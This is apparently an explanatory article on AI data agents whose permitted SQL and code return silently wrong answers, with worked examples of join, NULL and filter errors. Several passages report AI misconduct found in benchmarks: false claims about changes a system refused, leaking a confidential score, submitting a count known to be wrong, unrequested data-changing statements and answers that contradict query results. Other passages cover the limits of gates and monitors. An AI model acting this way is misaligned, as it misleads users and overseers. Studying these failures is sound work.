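# Permitted but silently wrong AI outputs in data analysis and code

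## What a safety gate checks and what it leaves unchecked

Organisations that let an AI system query their databases or write code for them usually restrict it with safety gates. A *safety gate* is a check that allows or blocks an action based on what the action may do or touch, such as a rule that permits only reading, or a list of tables the system may use. Gates can keep an AI system from deleting records or opening payroll records, but most have no information about whether its answers are right.

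Suppose a sales manager asks such a system for last month's revenue. The system writes a query that only reads data, from two tables that are both on the permitted list. The account has the right permissions, the query uses little compute, and a trial run shows no problems. Every control works properly and lets the query through. The system then reports a total that is too high, because the query counted some orders more than once.

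A *permitted output* is one that every gate in place has allowed. The manager's figure is also a *silent error*, a wrong output delivered with no error message, warning or refusal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way for data analysis, where a computation can run successfully and still not answer the question.

### Tables, queries, joins and tests

A database table is a grid in which each row represents one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the date or the amount. A query is a request to the database, usually written in a language called SQL. Some SQL statements only read data (SELECT), while others change or delete it (UPDATE, DELETE, DROP).

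A join combines two tables by matching rows that share a value. For example, joining an orders table to an items table on order number puts each order's date next to the price of each item in it. An order with three items then takes up three rows of the result.

*Text-to-SQL* means turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. A *data agent* also chooses the data, writes and runs the queries or code, and reports the result.

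A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's writer expected. A test suite is a collection of such tests.

### What each gate reads

The first gate is usually the account that the AI system logs in with. The database keeps a record of what each account may do to which tables and columns, and it checks every statement against that record. *Row Security Policies*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, gives an example in which a user named Alice requests a whole table of user accounts, including the column of scrambled passwords, and gets "permission denied". When she repeats the request without that column, the database returns the rows. It checks the account, the operation, the table and the columns, but not why Alice wants the rows.

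A read-only rule and a list of permitted tables both check the text of a database statement. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) describes a system that applies both to a data agent that answers questions about a payments company's fees. Software parses each statement before it reaches the database and checks it against five permitted tables and eleven forbidden operations. If a statement fails, the model receives the reason and can try again. A query that averages the wrong rows of a permitted table passes both checks.

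Row-level access is finer. The table's owner writes a condition, such as that managers may see only the accounts assigned to them, and the database removes every row that fails it before applying the user's own query. In one example from the PostgreSQL manual, an administrator who connects over a network instead of from the machine itself sees an empty table and no error message. This gate can therefore produce a silent error. A regional manager who asks for company revenue may get the sum for one region, with nothing to mark it as partial. The manual warns that such omissions could be disastrous in a backup, and it describes a setting that makes the database raise an error whenever a policy would filter the result. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies the same danger in questions that span permitted and forbidden data, and recommends that the agent reject the request, explain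 which part it is answering, or ask the user to narrow the question.

A cost limit checks how many bytes a query would read. Progress' *MaximumBytesBilled* (2023) documents one for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, which can charge by the amount of data a query reads. A query over the limit fails and costs nothing. Two queries that read the same columns can both pass this check even if one adds them up incorrectly.

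In a dry run, the database checks a query without executing it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, the dry run returns a message that the query validated successfully and would process 10,918 bytes. This check catches a misspelled column name, but not a query that uses the wrong column when that column exists.

Even running a query in full establishes little more about whether its answer is right. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write queries for 100 questions from a public benchmark. With plain prompting, 84 of the queries ran, and 20 returned the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Stronger models do better, but their queries can still run and return wrong answers. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent, built for Chicago's crime database, that validates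 its queries and retries when one fails. The loop repaired all 160 failed first attempts, so every final query ran. Four to six questions per run still came back wrong, mostly because the agent had read an ambiguous question differently or used different query logic. Those queries ran without errors, so the loop had nothing to repair.

Human approval is harder to classify because it depends on what the person sees. In *FactGate* (Wu, 2026), a person approves a task before it starts, including which data products, fields and scopes it may use and how many distinct facts it may release in total. Software then enforces those limits on every later query. The approver therefore decides on access before any answer exists. Someone who knows the business could catch a double count by reading the finished query, but reviewing a query's meaning is a different job from granting access and takes longer.

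Agents that call other software get similar checks at each call. The rule-based guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) examine the agent's plan and proposed call, then allow the call, block it or return a correction, such as a note that a required user ID is missing. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (W., 2026) groups permission gates with sandboxes (sealed environments for running code), output filters and monitors as measures that block dangerous actions before they happen. W. argues that these measures need to be paired with checkable evidence of what the agent did.

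For code, the gate is often the test suite, and a change that fails a test does not go into use. Passing shows only that the code gave the expected results on the inputs someone chose. If every order in the tests has one item, a revenue function that double-counts orders with more than one item will pass. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts and four tiers of checks for companies' AI agents, acknowledges that an agent can pass the fourth tier and still fail in a way the contract omitted. A test comes closer to checking correctness than a table list does, because it compares an answer with an expected one, but the expected answer can be wrong.

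### Permitted or blocked, right or wrong

Whether the gates allowed an output is separate from whether it was right. A blocked action counts as right if it would have given the right answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Ordinary success | Silent error, if it arrives with no warning |
| **Blocked** | False alarm | Error stopped |

Discussions of gates tend to focus on the bottom row, where false alarms can be common. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a system that checks what one AI agent hands to the next against a written contract, and read all 94 cases in which the system had halted the work. In 45 cases it stopped a defect planted for the experiment, and in 13 it stopped a genuine defect that had not been planted. In one, it properly escalated a case the agent could not decide. In the other 35, it halted correct work. Eight of those false alarms came from treating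 a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as a missing one. The Chicago agent had a milder version of the problem. Its relevance gate rejected eight of the benchmark's 96 questions in every run, which capped its accuracy at 91.7%.

The answers in the top left cell are also less reliable than they look. Dutta and Moharir checked the computation behind each correct answer and found that 11 of the 20 correct answers from plain prompting came from computations that failed their checks. A query that omits a filter can return the expected value on today's data and a wrong one after the next update.

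The top right cell contains all silent errors and also some that are not silent, such as a permitted wrong answer that carries a warning about incomplete data.

A crash is easy to distinguish from a silently wrong output. In *No Trace, No Claim*, Zhang (2026) reports both kinds of failure from one system, in which a language model plans queries over a database of connections between accounts. In the first live trial, the model's plans referred to result fields that did not exist, and none of the plans ran, so the failure was obvious. In another case, the database returned the first 100 of 343 matching rows and marked the page as truncated. The model ignored the mark, correctly counted the rows it had received and reported 100 reachable accounts.

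After a refusal, the user at least knows there is no answer. A policy violation depends on what the system was allowed to do or disclose, and the information involved may be accurate. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 12 of 19 models quoted a confidential score to a customer, which would be a violation even if the score was correct.

Deliberate deception is the hardest of these to distinguish from a silent error, because both leave the user with a false belief and no warning. The same benchmark recorded 290 rule-breaking runs in which the model also made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the system had refused. These runs do not establish whether any model meant to mislead, but comparing the model's report with the record of what happened reveals the false claim. That comparison would not catch the error in the revenue figure, because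 the agent accurately reported the result of its query but had chosen the wrong query.

### Why the gap is structural

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a function *g*(*h*, *a*, *s*), where *h* is the history of actions already carried out, *a* is the proposed action and *s* is a list of scores from any available judges. Before the proposed action takes effect, the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another action.

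Ray then considers the ideal case, in which a fixed set of reliable yes-or-no facts, called predicates, replaces the scores. He proves that such a gate can enforce a policy without ever interfering with compliant behaviour only if it can identify every violation at some definite step, using the history and its predicates. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets this condition because the gate can check it with a running total. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients also requires a judgment about what counts as personal information, so the gate is only as reliable as that judgment. Ray states that his guarantees are relative to the predicates supplied and do not amount to general semantic safety.

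To check correctness, a gate also needs a predicate, and this one is harder to supply. Blocking the manager's wrong total would require a predicate for what the manager means by "revenue", and usually nobody has supplied one. Dutta and Moharir show how many ways a system can misread an ordinary request. Suppose an analyst wants to rank a company's regions by how much revenue the average active customer brought in during the previous quarter, leaving out trial accounts, and asks for the top one. A system might total the revenue instead of averaging it, include the trial accounts, group by sales office, or use the calendar quarter when the company reports by fiscal quarter. Each of these queries is valid and returns a plausible region. The analyst knows which meaning was intended, perhaps without ever having had to spell it out.

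Documenting what the data means does not make the gate check it. One question in Ye's study asks for the average fee on a 50-euro credit transaction. In the company's fee table, a blank entry means that the rule applies to every kind of transaction. A query that keeps only the rows marked as credit gives 0.353053, while one that also keeps the blanks gives the correct 0.352294. Both queries read the same permitted table, so checking the table list and operation rules cannot separate the correct query from the wrong one. The company's manual explains the blanks, but in prose that the model has to read and apply. Even the agent that had both good documentation and the gates sometimes calculated incorrectly. On another fee question, it returned 0.125516 when the reference answer was 0.126459.

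### When a rule makes a wrong answer blockable

The gap closes for a particular error when someone writes the relevant meaning as a rule that software can check. Elina describes a case almost identical to the revenue example. In an online-retail workflow, one agent kept double-counting marketplace revenue, an error the experimenters had not planted. The first version of the checker logged a warning and let the work continue. Elina later made it a blocking rule, which is possible because the total can be checked against the transactions it came from. In her discount example, a 40% discount is calculated correctly and produces a well-formed invoice, so the checker can reject it only once the contract on file has a 10% limit.

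Some rules need no knowledge of the particular business. One agent in Yan and colleagues' tests was asked to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows matched and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. Their system rejects such a join before it runs and requires either a pairing condition or a statement that every combination is intended. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if it has read the column's complete list of values and found only "USA" and "Canada". If it has read only part of the column, it allows the filter, because the missing value might be further down. A rule also worked for Zhang's truncated page. When the system carried forward the mark that the page was incomplete and checked claims against it, it caught all 15 constructed cases of the error, compared with none when the rule was switched off.

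Each of these rules covers a mistake that someone had foreseen or already met, and the rule itself can be wrong. Four of the false alarms in Elina's audit came from comparing a correct decision to pay nothing on an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid claim. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the answer is right, either. Elina lists the possible reasons a rule raises no alarm: the defect never arose, an earlier halt came first, the agent corrected itself, the rule was reading the wrong field, or the work was valid. Even in the last case, the rule establishes only that the work is valid in the respect it checks.

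## How a permitted query returns the wrong number

Two small tables are enough to reproduce the sales manager's inflated revenue figure. The orders table has one row per order:

| order_id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 2 | $200 |

The items table has one row per item, with three rows for order 1 and one for order 2. A table's *grain* is what a single row represents, so the grain is an order in the first table and an item in the second. True revenue is $300.

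An AI system might bring in the items table because it expects to filter by product, and write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The database carries out the join first and gets four rows:

| order_id | item | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | $100 |
| 1 | bulb | $100 |
| 1 | cable | $100 |
| 2 | chair | $200 |

It then sums the last column and returns $500. This repetition of rows, which happens when a join matches one row to several, is called a *fan-out*.

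The manager sees only the final sum. Someone who looked at the four joined rows might notice the repeated $100, but the query doesn't return those rows. Searching them for duplicates wouldn't reveal the error, because each row has a different item. The join condition is also correct, since it matches every item to its own order. The mistake is that the query adds each order's amount once per item instead of once per order.

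The size of the error depends on the data. The query would be right if every order had one item, so it could work for months and then return wrong numbers when customers start buying several items at once. A fan-out can also lower a figure. The average order value is $150, but averaging the joined rows gives $125 because the cheaper order appears three times.

People make this mistake too. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) describes a customer named Jane who places one $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone. The query a person would naturally write for her spending on electronics joins the order to its items, so it counts the $1,000 twice and returns $2,000.

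SQL's DISTINCT keyword removes repeats, but it doesn't reliably fix this error. As Aref and colleagues point out, SELECT DISTINCT does nothing here, because it acts on the final result after the database has computed the wrong sum. `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` counts each different amount once. On the two orders above it returns $300, which is correct only because the amounts differ. If order 2 also cost $100, true revenue would be $200, but the query would return $100.

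A sound repair keeps the calculation at the grain of an order. For total revenue, the query can leave out the items table. If the manager wants only orders that include electronics, the query can use the items table to select orders without joining it:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM items i
              WHERE i.order_id = o.order_id
                AND i.category = 'electronics');
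```

This counts each qualifying order once, at its full value. A manager who wanted the sales of electronics alone would need item prices, because an order containing a laptop may also contain a desk.

### Joins that lose rows

Joins can also remove rows that the question was about. Suppose an app has ten users, and four of them have started a feature and completed 75% of it on average. The users table has ten rows, and the progress table has four.

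```sql
SELECT AVG(p.completion)
FROM users u
JOIN progress p ON p.user_id = u.user_id;
```

A plain JOIN (an inner join) keeps only users who appear in both tables, so it drops the six who never started, and the query returns 75%. If the person asking wants those six counted as zero, the answer is (4 × 75% + 6 × 0%) / 10, or 30%.

Changing JOIN to LEFT JOIN keeps all ten users, but the answer stays at 75% because the six non-starters have blank completion values, which AVG skips. To count them, the query must also turn the blanks into zeros, with `AVG(COALESCE(p.completion, 0))`. The 75% is the correct average among people who started, but it is a silent error when the question was about everyone.

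The example is adapted from KDnuggets' *SQL vs Pandas vs AI Agents*, in which Nate Rosidi asked a Claude model for the average completion of each feature in an app. He stated in the prompt that users who never started count as 0%, and he attributes the correct answer to that sentence. Without it, he writes, the agent uses an inner join and every average goes up.

Even with that sentence, the queries don't fully follow the prompt. The model's SQL, Rosidi's own SQL and his Python version all start from a list of features, not a list of users, so they add a zero only for a feature that nobody has started. A user who started one feature but not another would be missing from the second feature's average. All three versions returned the same numbers, so comparing them could not reveal the omission.

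### Filters, blanks and dates

A missing filter rarely makes a query fail. If the shop's table has a third order, worth $50, that the customer cancelled, a query that doesn't filter by order status reports revenue of $350, which wrongly includes the cancelled order.

The obvious repair is `WHERE status <> 'cancelled'`, where `<>` means "is not equal to". Suppose the shop marks order 1 as paid and leaves the status of order 2 blank. The repaired query then returns $100. SQL represents a blank as NULL, and comparing NULL with a value gives *unknown*, a third result besides true and false. A WHERE clause keeps only rows whose condition is true, so the query drops order 2 along with the cancelled order.

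The meaning of a blank, or NULL, in a database depends on who left it. Aref and colleagues cite a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of NULL. A blank could mean, among other things, that the field does not apply, that nobody knows the value yet, or that the value is confidential.

In the fee table that Ye studied, a blank meant "any type", and overlooking this changed the answer by only about 0.2%. The error can be much larger. Suppose a table has three rules, with fees of 0.40 for credit transactions, 0.10 for debit transactions, and 0.20 where the type is blank. The average fee for a credit transaction is 0.30 because the blank rule also applies, but a query that skips that rule returns 0.40.

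This mistake is more likely when rules have several fields. *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes a task to find every fee that applies to a merchant on a given date. According to *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025), the benchmark's fee rules have fields for the card scheme, the merchant's category and monthly volume, the speed of payment capture, and whether the transaction uses credit. When a blank means "any", a query that compares each field directly excludes every rule with a blank in at least one of the fields it checks.

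Blanks can also make a query return no rows. Suppose a query lists customers whose numbers are NOT IN a table of blocked accounts, and that table contains one blank entry. The database can't confirm that any customer's number differs from the blank, so it returns no customers. Aref and colleagues write one request in three ways that most people would consider equivalent. On one pair of tiny tables containing blanks, the three queries return no rows, one row and two rows.

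A filter can also use a value that the database stores differently. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query misspelled the stored name of the branch and looked for the gender "Female" where the database has "F". It returned 0, while the correct answer was 26. A zero might make someone suspicious, but with both filters corrected the query would still have returned 23, because it also matched client numbers to account numbers. Such a join finds a match wherever the two numbers are the same, even though client 5 may not own account 5.

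A query about dates needs both the right date column and the right period. If a customer places order 2 on 31 January and pays on 2 February, the shop's January revenue is $300 by order date and $100 by payment date. An agent can also choose the right column but the wrong months. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reports about simulated companies. One agent correctly found that complaints about a defective cotton top peaked from June to September. It then had to compare sales in the peak months with sales in the same months a year later, but it used April to September, the full period of the defect. In two other runs, the same agent used the right months.

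### Totals, averages and groups

A query can select the right rows and still summarise them incorrectly. *LLMSQL* (2025), a revision of an older text-to-SQL benchmark, includes a question about how many people attended games against the Twins. A human annotator's original query used COUNT, which returns the number of games, instead of SUM, which adds up the attendance figures. This error is easy to notice because attendance at a single game ran to tens of thousands.

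Averaging ratios can produce a wrong number that looks plausible. Suppose 1 of 2 visitors to a small shop buys something (50%), as do 10 of 100 visitors to a large shop (10%). The average of the two rates is 30%, but 11 of all 102 visitors bought something, or about 11%. The 30% figure weights shops equally, and the 11% figure weights visitors equally. A manager who asks for "the average conversion rate" could mean either.

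A comparison of overall rates can mislead for a related reason. In one of the simulated companies in Kłeczek and colleagues' benchmark, the polish of an advertising image has no direct effect on clicks, but the company used polished images more often for popular subjects such as festivals. Polished images seem to attract more clicks than casual photographs, with a gap of 8.35% overall but only 3.88% when each image is compared with others on the same subject.

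Grouping errors occur when a query combines things that should stay separate. If two customers are both named Ana Silva, a query that totals spending by name reports one customer with their combined spending. Grouping by customer number keeps them apart. A query can also miss ties. If two customers share the highest total, a query that sorts by spending and takes the top row returns only one of them. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes corrections to reference queries that lost tied rows this way.

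### Which errors are most common

The best available breakdown comes from *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested four SQL-specialised models on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a benchmark of public databases. The study compared each model's answer with the reference answer on many versions of the database, each containing different data. An AI reviewer then examined 742 distinct question-query pairs whose results had differed from the reference. It labelled 288 of them semantic errors, meaning that the query answered the question wrongly, and attributed most of the others to unclear questions or suspected faults in the reference queries.

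| Type of error | What goes wrong | Cases | Share of 288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | The query keeps or drops the wrong rows | 129 | 45% |
| Wrong join | It connects the wrong tables or rows | 44 | 15% |
| Wrong aggregate | It counts, sums or averages incorrectly | 31 | 11% |
| Wrong grouping | It merges or splits the wrong things | 30 | 10% |
| Wrong set operation | It combines or subtracts lists incorrectly | 26 | 9% |
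| Wrong order or limit | It sorts incorrectly or returns too few or too many rows | 19 | 7% |
| Wrong projection | It returns the wrong columns | 9 | 3% |

Human experts did not check these seven labels. The categories also don't isolate the fan-out, which could count as a wrong join or a wrong aggregate, so the table gives no rate for the $500 error.

Sixty-five of the 288 queries returned the expected result on the benchmark's own database and went wrong only on other versions of the data. Their mix of errors is quite different, with 24 wrong filters, 24 wrong groupings and only three wrong joins. A check against the original data would therefore have missed 24 of the 30 grouping errors. Many of these came from grouping by name instead of by a unique number, which causes no error until two people share a name.

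The breakdown also depends on what a benchmark counts as an error. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) classifies the errors in 930 queries marked incorrect on part of BIRD, another public benchmark. In 627 cases, the result contained the expected data plus at least one unnecessary column, and usually only one. These cases made up 93% of the errors in output format. A person reading the result could often ignore the extra column, so a breakdown that includes such cases is less useful for estimating how often people receive wrong numbers.

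### Valid queries about the wrong thing

Many errors in analyzing company data have little to do with SQL. Gong and colleagues describe a sales table with separate columns for gross and net sales. If a shop has $300 in gross sales and $40 in refunds, "total sales" could mean $300 or $260. They also describe a database with both a `dept` table and a `department` table, where choosing the wrong one gives the wrong average salaries.

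*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of problem at the scale of a large company. It simulates a year of a food-delivery platform in New York, with 81 million orders, recorded in 235 database tables. Because the data is simulated, the true answers are known even where no single table contains them. Agents had to investigate the tables and submit figures, forecasts or decisions for 210 tasks. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them.

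The researchers left out the outdated tables and conflicting figures that build up in real companies, so none of the errors came from contradictory records. They say many of the failures came from applying a sound method to the wrong record, quantity or objective.

In one task, models had to count the location reports that an app on couriers' phones had sent each month. While a courier is online and waiting for a job, the app sends a report every half hour, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs across different models and levels of reasoning effort, 46 got all 12 monthly counts wrong. In 29 of those, the January figure was 13,575,751, the number of reports in the database, which was about 7% lower than the 14,541,453 the app had sent. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count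 anyway. Only one run, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, added the missing reports back.

Another task was to find out whether discount offers had paid off among members of the platform's subscription programme and among other customers. The database records membership in two places, as a contract with start and end dates and as a history of payments. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays open for about two more weeks. During those weeks, the customer is a member according to the contract but not the payment history.

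Twenty-four of the 47 runs relied on the contract dates. Seven of these got everything else right to within a few dollars. The more careful version of the contract rule overstated the number of offers sent to members by only 7,664, or 0.9%. But some groups in the report had only a few hundred offers, so the estimated gain from an offer changed by as much as $3,610 per 1,000 messages, and for one offer the estimate changed sign.

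Only three runs produced the right table. Each rebuilt membership from the payment history and compared it with orders on which the platform had applied a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, but started again after finding 1,057 orders on a single day that its rule attributed to members but that had received no benefit. Claude Opus 5.5, at a lower level of effort, checked only whether orders with a benefit fell within its membership dates. It found that 99.9% did, but this check couldn't reveal people whom the rule wrongly counted as members.

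Date columns caused a similar split in a task on payments that the platform had withheld from restaurants. GPT-6 Astra used the date of each payment, and Claude Opus 5.5 used the date the payment cleared the bank. The task asked for the amount withheld multiplied by the number of days, and the Opus figure was 7.3% higher than Astra's and wrong. Their year-end balances were identical, so checking only those would not have revealed the error.

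Some questions also allow a wrong reading that fits the data well. One task asked how many orders the platform had turned away because kitchens were full. The correct answer for January was 5,811, but 27 of the 47 runs returned 12,580 and the other 20 returned 1,531. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 found the code that the platform records when it refuses an order for lack of capacity, but chose to use the reason that restaurants enter when they reject an order themselves. Once the prompt explained the difference, 18 of the 47 runs passed. Tomitsuka and colleagues accept that their original wording contributed to the failures.

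An agent can also measure carefully but optimise for the wrong goal. Asked where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, GPT-6 Astra removed bonuses where they attracted the fewest extra hours of work. But the platform pays these bonuses to avoid the higher rates it must offer when couriers are scarce. Under the simulation's model of courier behaviour, Astra's plan lost $86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same share would have saved $402,037. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses and saved $3.09 million. Both plans met the budget, so a budget check alone would have passed both.

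Across the benchmark's dashboard tasks, 1,750 submitted data sources met the structural requirements, but 1,171 of them (66.9%) scored zero on their values. A single wrong cell is enough for a zero, and the count includes weak models and low effort settings.

Companies often name one table as the official source for a measure, but agents don't always use it. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of an agent at a large online marketplace on 50 business questions, three times each. The more capable version used a table other than the official one in 15 of 30 runs on finance questions. In one of those runs, the revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the expected ones, so the answer alone gave little sign of the problem. This version also changed its tables or its interpretation between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, so a manager who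 asked the same question twice could get answers based on different definitions.

### Errors after the query

An agent can also misreport a correct query result. Suppose a query returns revenue of $300 for January and $330 for February, and the agent writes that revenue fell by 10%. No check on the query would catch this error. Kolli and colleagues found clear contradictions between the query result and the written answer in 8 of 150 runs (5.3%) by the less capable version of their agent and 11 of 150 (7.3%) by the more capable one. The less capable version refused early in 73% of its runs, so it had fewer chances to contradict a query result.

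Agents also reuse results. If an agent saves the shop's revenue as $500 and later divides it by two orders, it reports an average order value of $250 instead of $150. The division is correct, and the join that caused the error doesn't appear in the second answer.

Kłeczek and colleagues measured how far such errors spread. Their agents received all the questions for a report at once, 58 questions across three simulated companies, and decided which results to share between answers. The researchers traced 252 failures by four combinations of model and agent software. Answers that failed because they reused another question's result accounted for 29% of all lost points, or 42.2% with the original errors included. Each original error caused about two more answers to fail on average.

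In one run, an agent had to sort advertising images by subject. It looked at one image, wrote a fixed list of 12 generic labels and used that list to classify every image. The list missed some of the subjects, and four later answers about customer interests, budgets and creative strategy failed because they depended on the resulting groups.

Misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of the lost points, more than any other cause, but they usually affected only one question. The errors that spread to other questions came mostly from poor handling of text and images, such as matching keywords where the agent needed to understand a document. Simple data errors, such as a wrong filter on a numeric column, accounted for only 1.8%, far below the share of wrong filters on Spider-Realistic. The two benchmarks test different work. The tables in these reports were few and well documented, and much of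 the difficulty lay in documents, reviews and pictures. Three AI models graded the answers, and the researchers have not yet compared the grades with human ones.

Whether errors spread can matter more than how many there are. On the advertising report, two agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 30% and 41% of the available points. The better agent lost more points to isolated mistakes (30% compared with 23%), but none of its mistakes spread to another answer.

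## What happens to accuracy when gates are added

An experiment on whether gates make answers more accurate has to score permission and correctness separately. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) does this by adding job roles and column permissions to three existing benchmarks. It checks each generated query against both the role's permissions and the reference answer.

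An example in their paper shows, probably by accident, why both checks are needed. A sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The generated query joins employees to sales and averages the sale amounts in each department, and the database rejects it because the analyst may not read employee records. The query returns the average size of a sale, although Fei and colleagues describe it as matching the analyst's intent. If a department's only employee made ten sales of $100, revenue per employee is $1,000, but the query returns $100. A colleague with access to both tables could run it and get a ranking by the wrong measure.

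### The same rules with and without documentation

Ye kept the gates in place and removed the documentation, using the DABstep tasks about a payments company's fees. The 332 hard tasks mostly require knowledge of the company's fee rules, not unusual SQL. Ye wrote a *data contract*, a file that explains what the data means and how to compute each measure, and also lists the permitted tables and forbidden operations. Each of four models then worked under four conditions:

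- **Table structure only.** The agent could inspect the tables and run any SQL, with no documentation or rules.
- **Manual in the prompt.** The agent had the same unrestricted tools, plus the full text of the company's manual.
- **Emptied contract.** The agent had tools for looking up definitions, and software checked its queries against the rules. But a script had deleted every explanation and formula, so a lookup returned only a message that no documentation was available.
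- **Full contract.** The tools and rules were identical, with the explanations and formulas restored.

The table gives the share of hard tasks answered correctly and the number of data-changing statements that the agents submitted across all tasks.

| Condition | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Data-changing statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% | 51 |
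| Manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% | 115 |
| Emptied contract | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% | 0 |
| Full contract | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% | 0 |

Safety results were the same with the emptied contract as with the full one, but accuracy was 26 to 36 points lower. Someone who monitored only the data-changing statements could not tell the two contracts apart. Even with the full contract, the models got between 23% and 45% of the hard tasks wrong.

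The 166 data-changing statements came from agents trying to finish their work, often by saving intermediate results in a table. Two of these attempts changed the database. In one, DeepSeek lost a temporary table because each query opened a new connection, so it switched to permanent tables, and it also answered the question incorrectly.

With either contract, the software never had to block such a statement, because the models didn't attempt any of the forbidden operations listed in the prompt. The zeros are therefore evidence that these models followed written rules, but they don't test whether the software would have enforced them.

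The package of rules and tools improved accuracy somewhat. Compared with table structure only, the emptied contract added 14 to 15 points for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, 5 for GLM and nothing for DeepSeek. But the package included an instruction to look things up before writing SQL, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone.

How the documentation reached the agent also mattered. On 97 tasks that depend on six parts of the fee rules, GPT-5.6 included all six in its query 98% of the time with the full contract and 4% of the time with the manual. Ye attributes this to position: the contract returns one rule when the agent asks for it, while the manual puts that rule in the middle of a long prompt. The contract also explains that some columns mark "any value" with an empty list instead of a blank, which the manual never mentions. Misreading those lists would change the answer on 87 of 97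 tasks that match fees to payments.

The result covers one domain, and 294 of the 332 hard tasks are about fees. On the other 38, the full contract had no detectable advantage over the manual. GPT-5.6 got 11 of those right with the contract, 10 with the manual and 14 with only the table structure. Ye ran each model once. A near-repeat with GLM reached similar overall accuracy but changed the verdict on 94 of 401 tasks.

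The accuracy figures are also a few points too high, because Ye had to reconstruct the benchmark's unpublished reference answers. When the benchmark's organisers graded GLM on all 378 hard tasks, it scored 51.9% with the full contract and 18.8% with the manual. Ye doesn't report how many wrong answers came with a warning, so none of these figures is a silent-error rate.

### Access rules and correct totals

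*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) scored four systems built on Claude Opus 4.8 on access violations, missing filters and correct results. The simplest was given only the table structure. Another retrieved descriptions of tables and columns that matched words in the question. A definitions-only system received approved formulas and filters for each business measure. The fourth system, also called GROUND, added the approved joins and the access condition for the user asking, checked each query against all of these, and sent failed queries back for correction.

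Pillai tested them on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data and 40 about real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator. He wrote the reference queries for the complaints data by hand.

| Data | System | Access violations | Missing filters | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers | Table structure only | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Car dealers | Retrieved descriptions | 53% | 53% | 0% |
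| Car dealers | Definitions only | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Car dealers | GROUND | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Complaints | Table structure only | 33% | 73% | 65% |
| Complaints | Retrieved descriptions | 25% | 63% | 62% |
| Complaints | Definitions only | 33% | 0% | 68% |
| Complaints | GROUND | 0% | 0% | 100% |

One of the three measures can improve much more than the others. On the complaints data, definitions removed every missing-filter error but left access violations at 33% and raised correct results by only three points.

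Only GROUND received the rule about what each user may see, which makes the access violations less surprising. A database with row-level security would have applied such a rule automatically. Access also affects the accuracy scores. If a West region manager asks for revenue, the reference answer covers only the West, so a national total counts as wrong. On the dealer data, the definitions-only system got 41 of 82 answers wrong and broke the access rule on 35 questions, so the wrong scope may explain most of its errors.

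It is unclear how much GROUND's checks added, because no system received the access rule without them. On the dealer data, the checks sent back queries for only 9 of 82 questions, so Opus usually complied on its first attempt once it had the rules. GROUND also uses the same checks to approve and score queries, which makes a zero close to guaranteed.

Comparing models shows more clearly that safety and accuracy are separate. On 40 harder questions, GROUND had no access violations or missing filters with any of four models, in three runs each. It returned correct results 91% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 86% with Opus 4.8, 60% with GPT-5.2 and 25% with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. Llama averaged 32% in the two systems without definitions, so GROUND removed its violations without making it more accurate. Only 63% of Llama's queries ran, so many of its failures were visible,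 but roughly 38% of its queries ran and returned a wrong result.

### When breaking the rule is the error

In customer service, taking a forbidden action can itself be the mistake. τ²-bench simulates customers who ask an agent to change flights or shop orders. The agent must follow a written policy, and the benchmark scores each run largely by whether the database ends in the right state.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn these policies into rules and software to block any action that broke one. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. The paper measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules.

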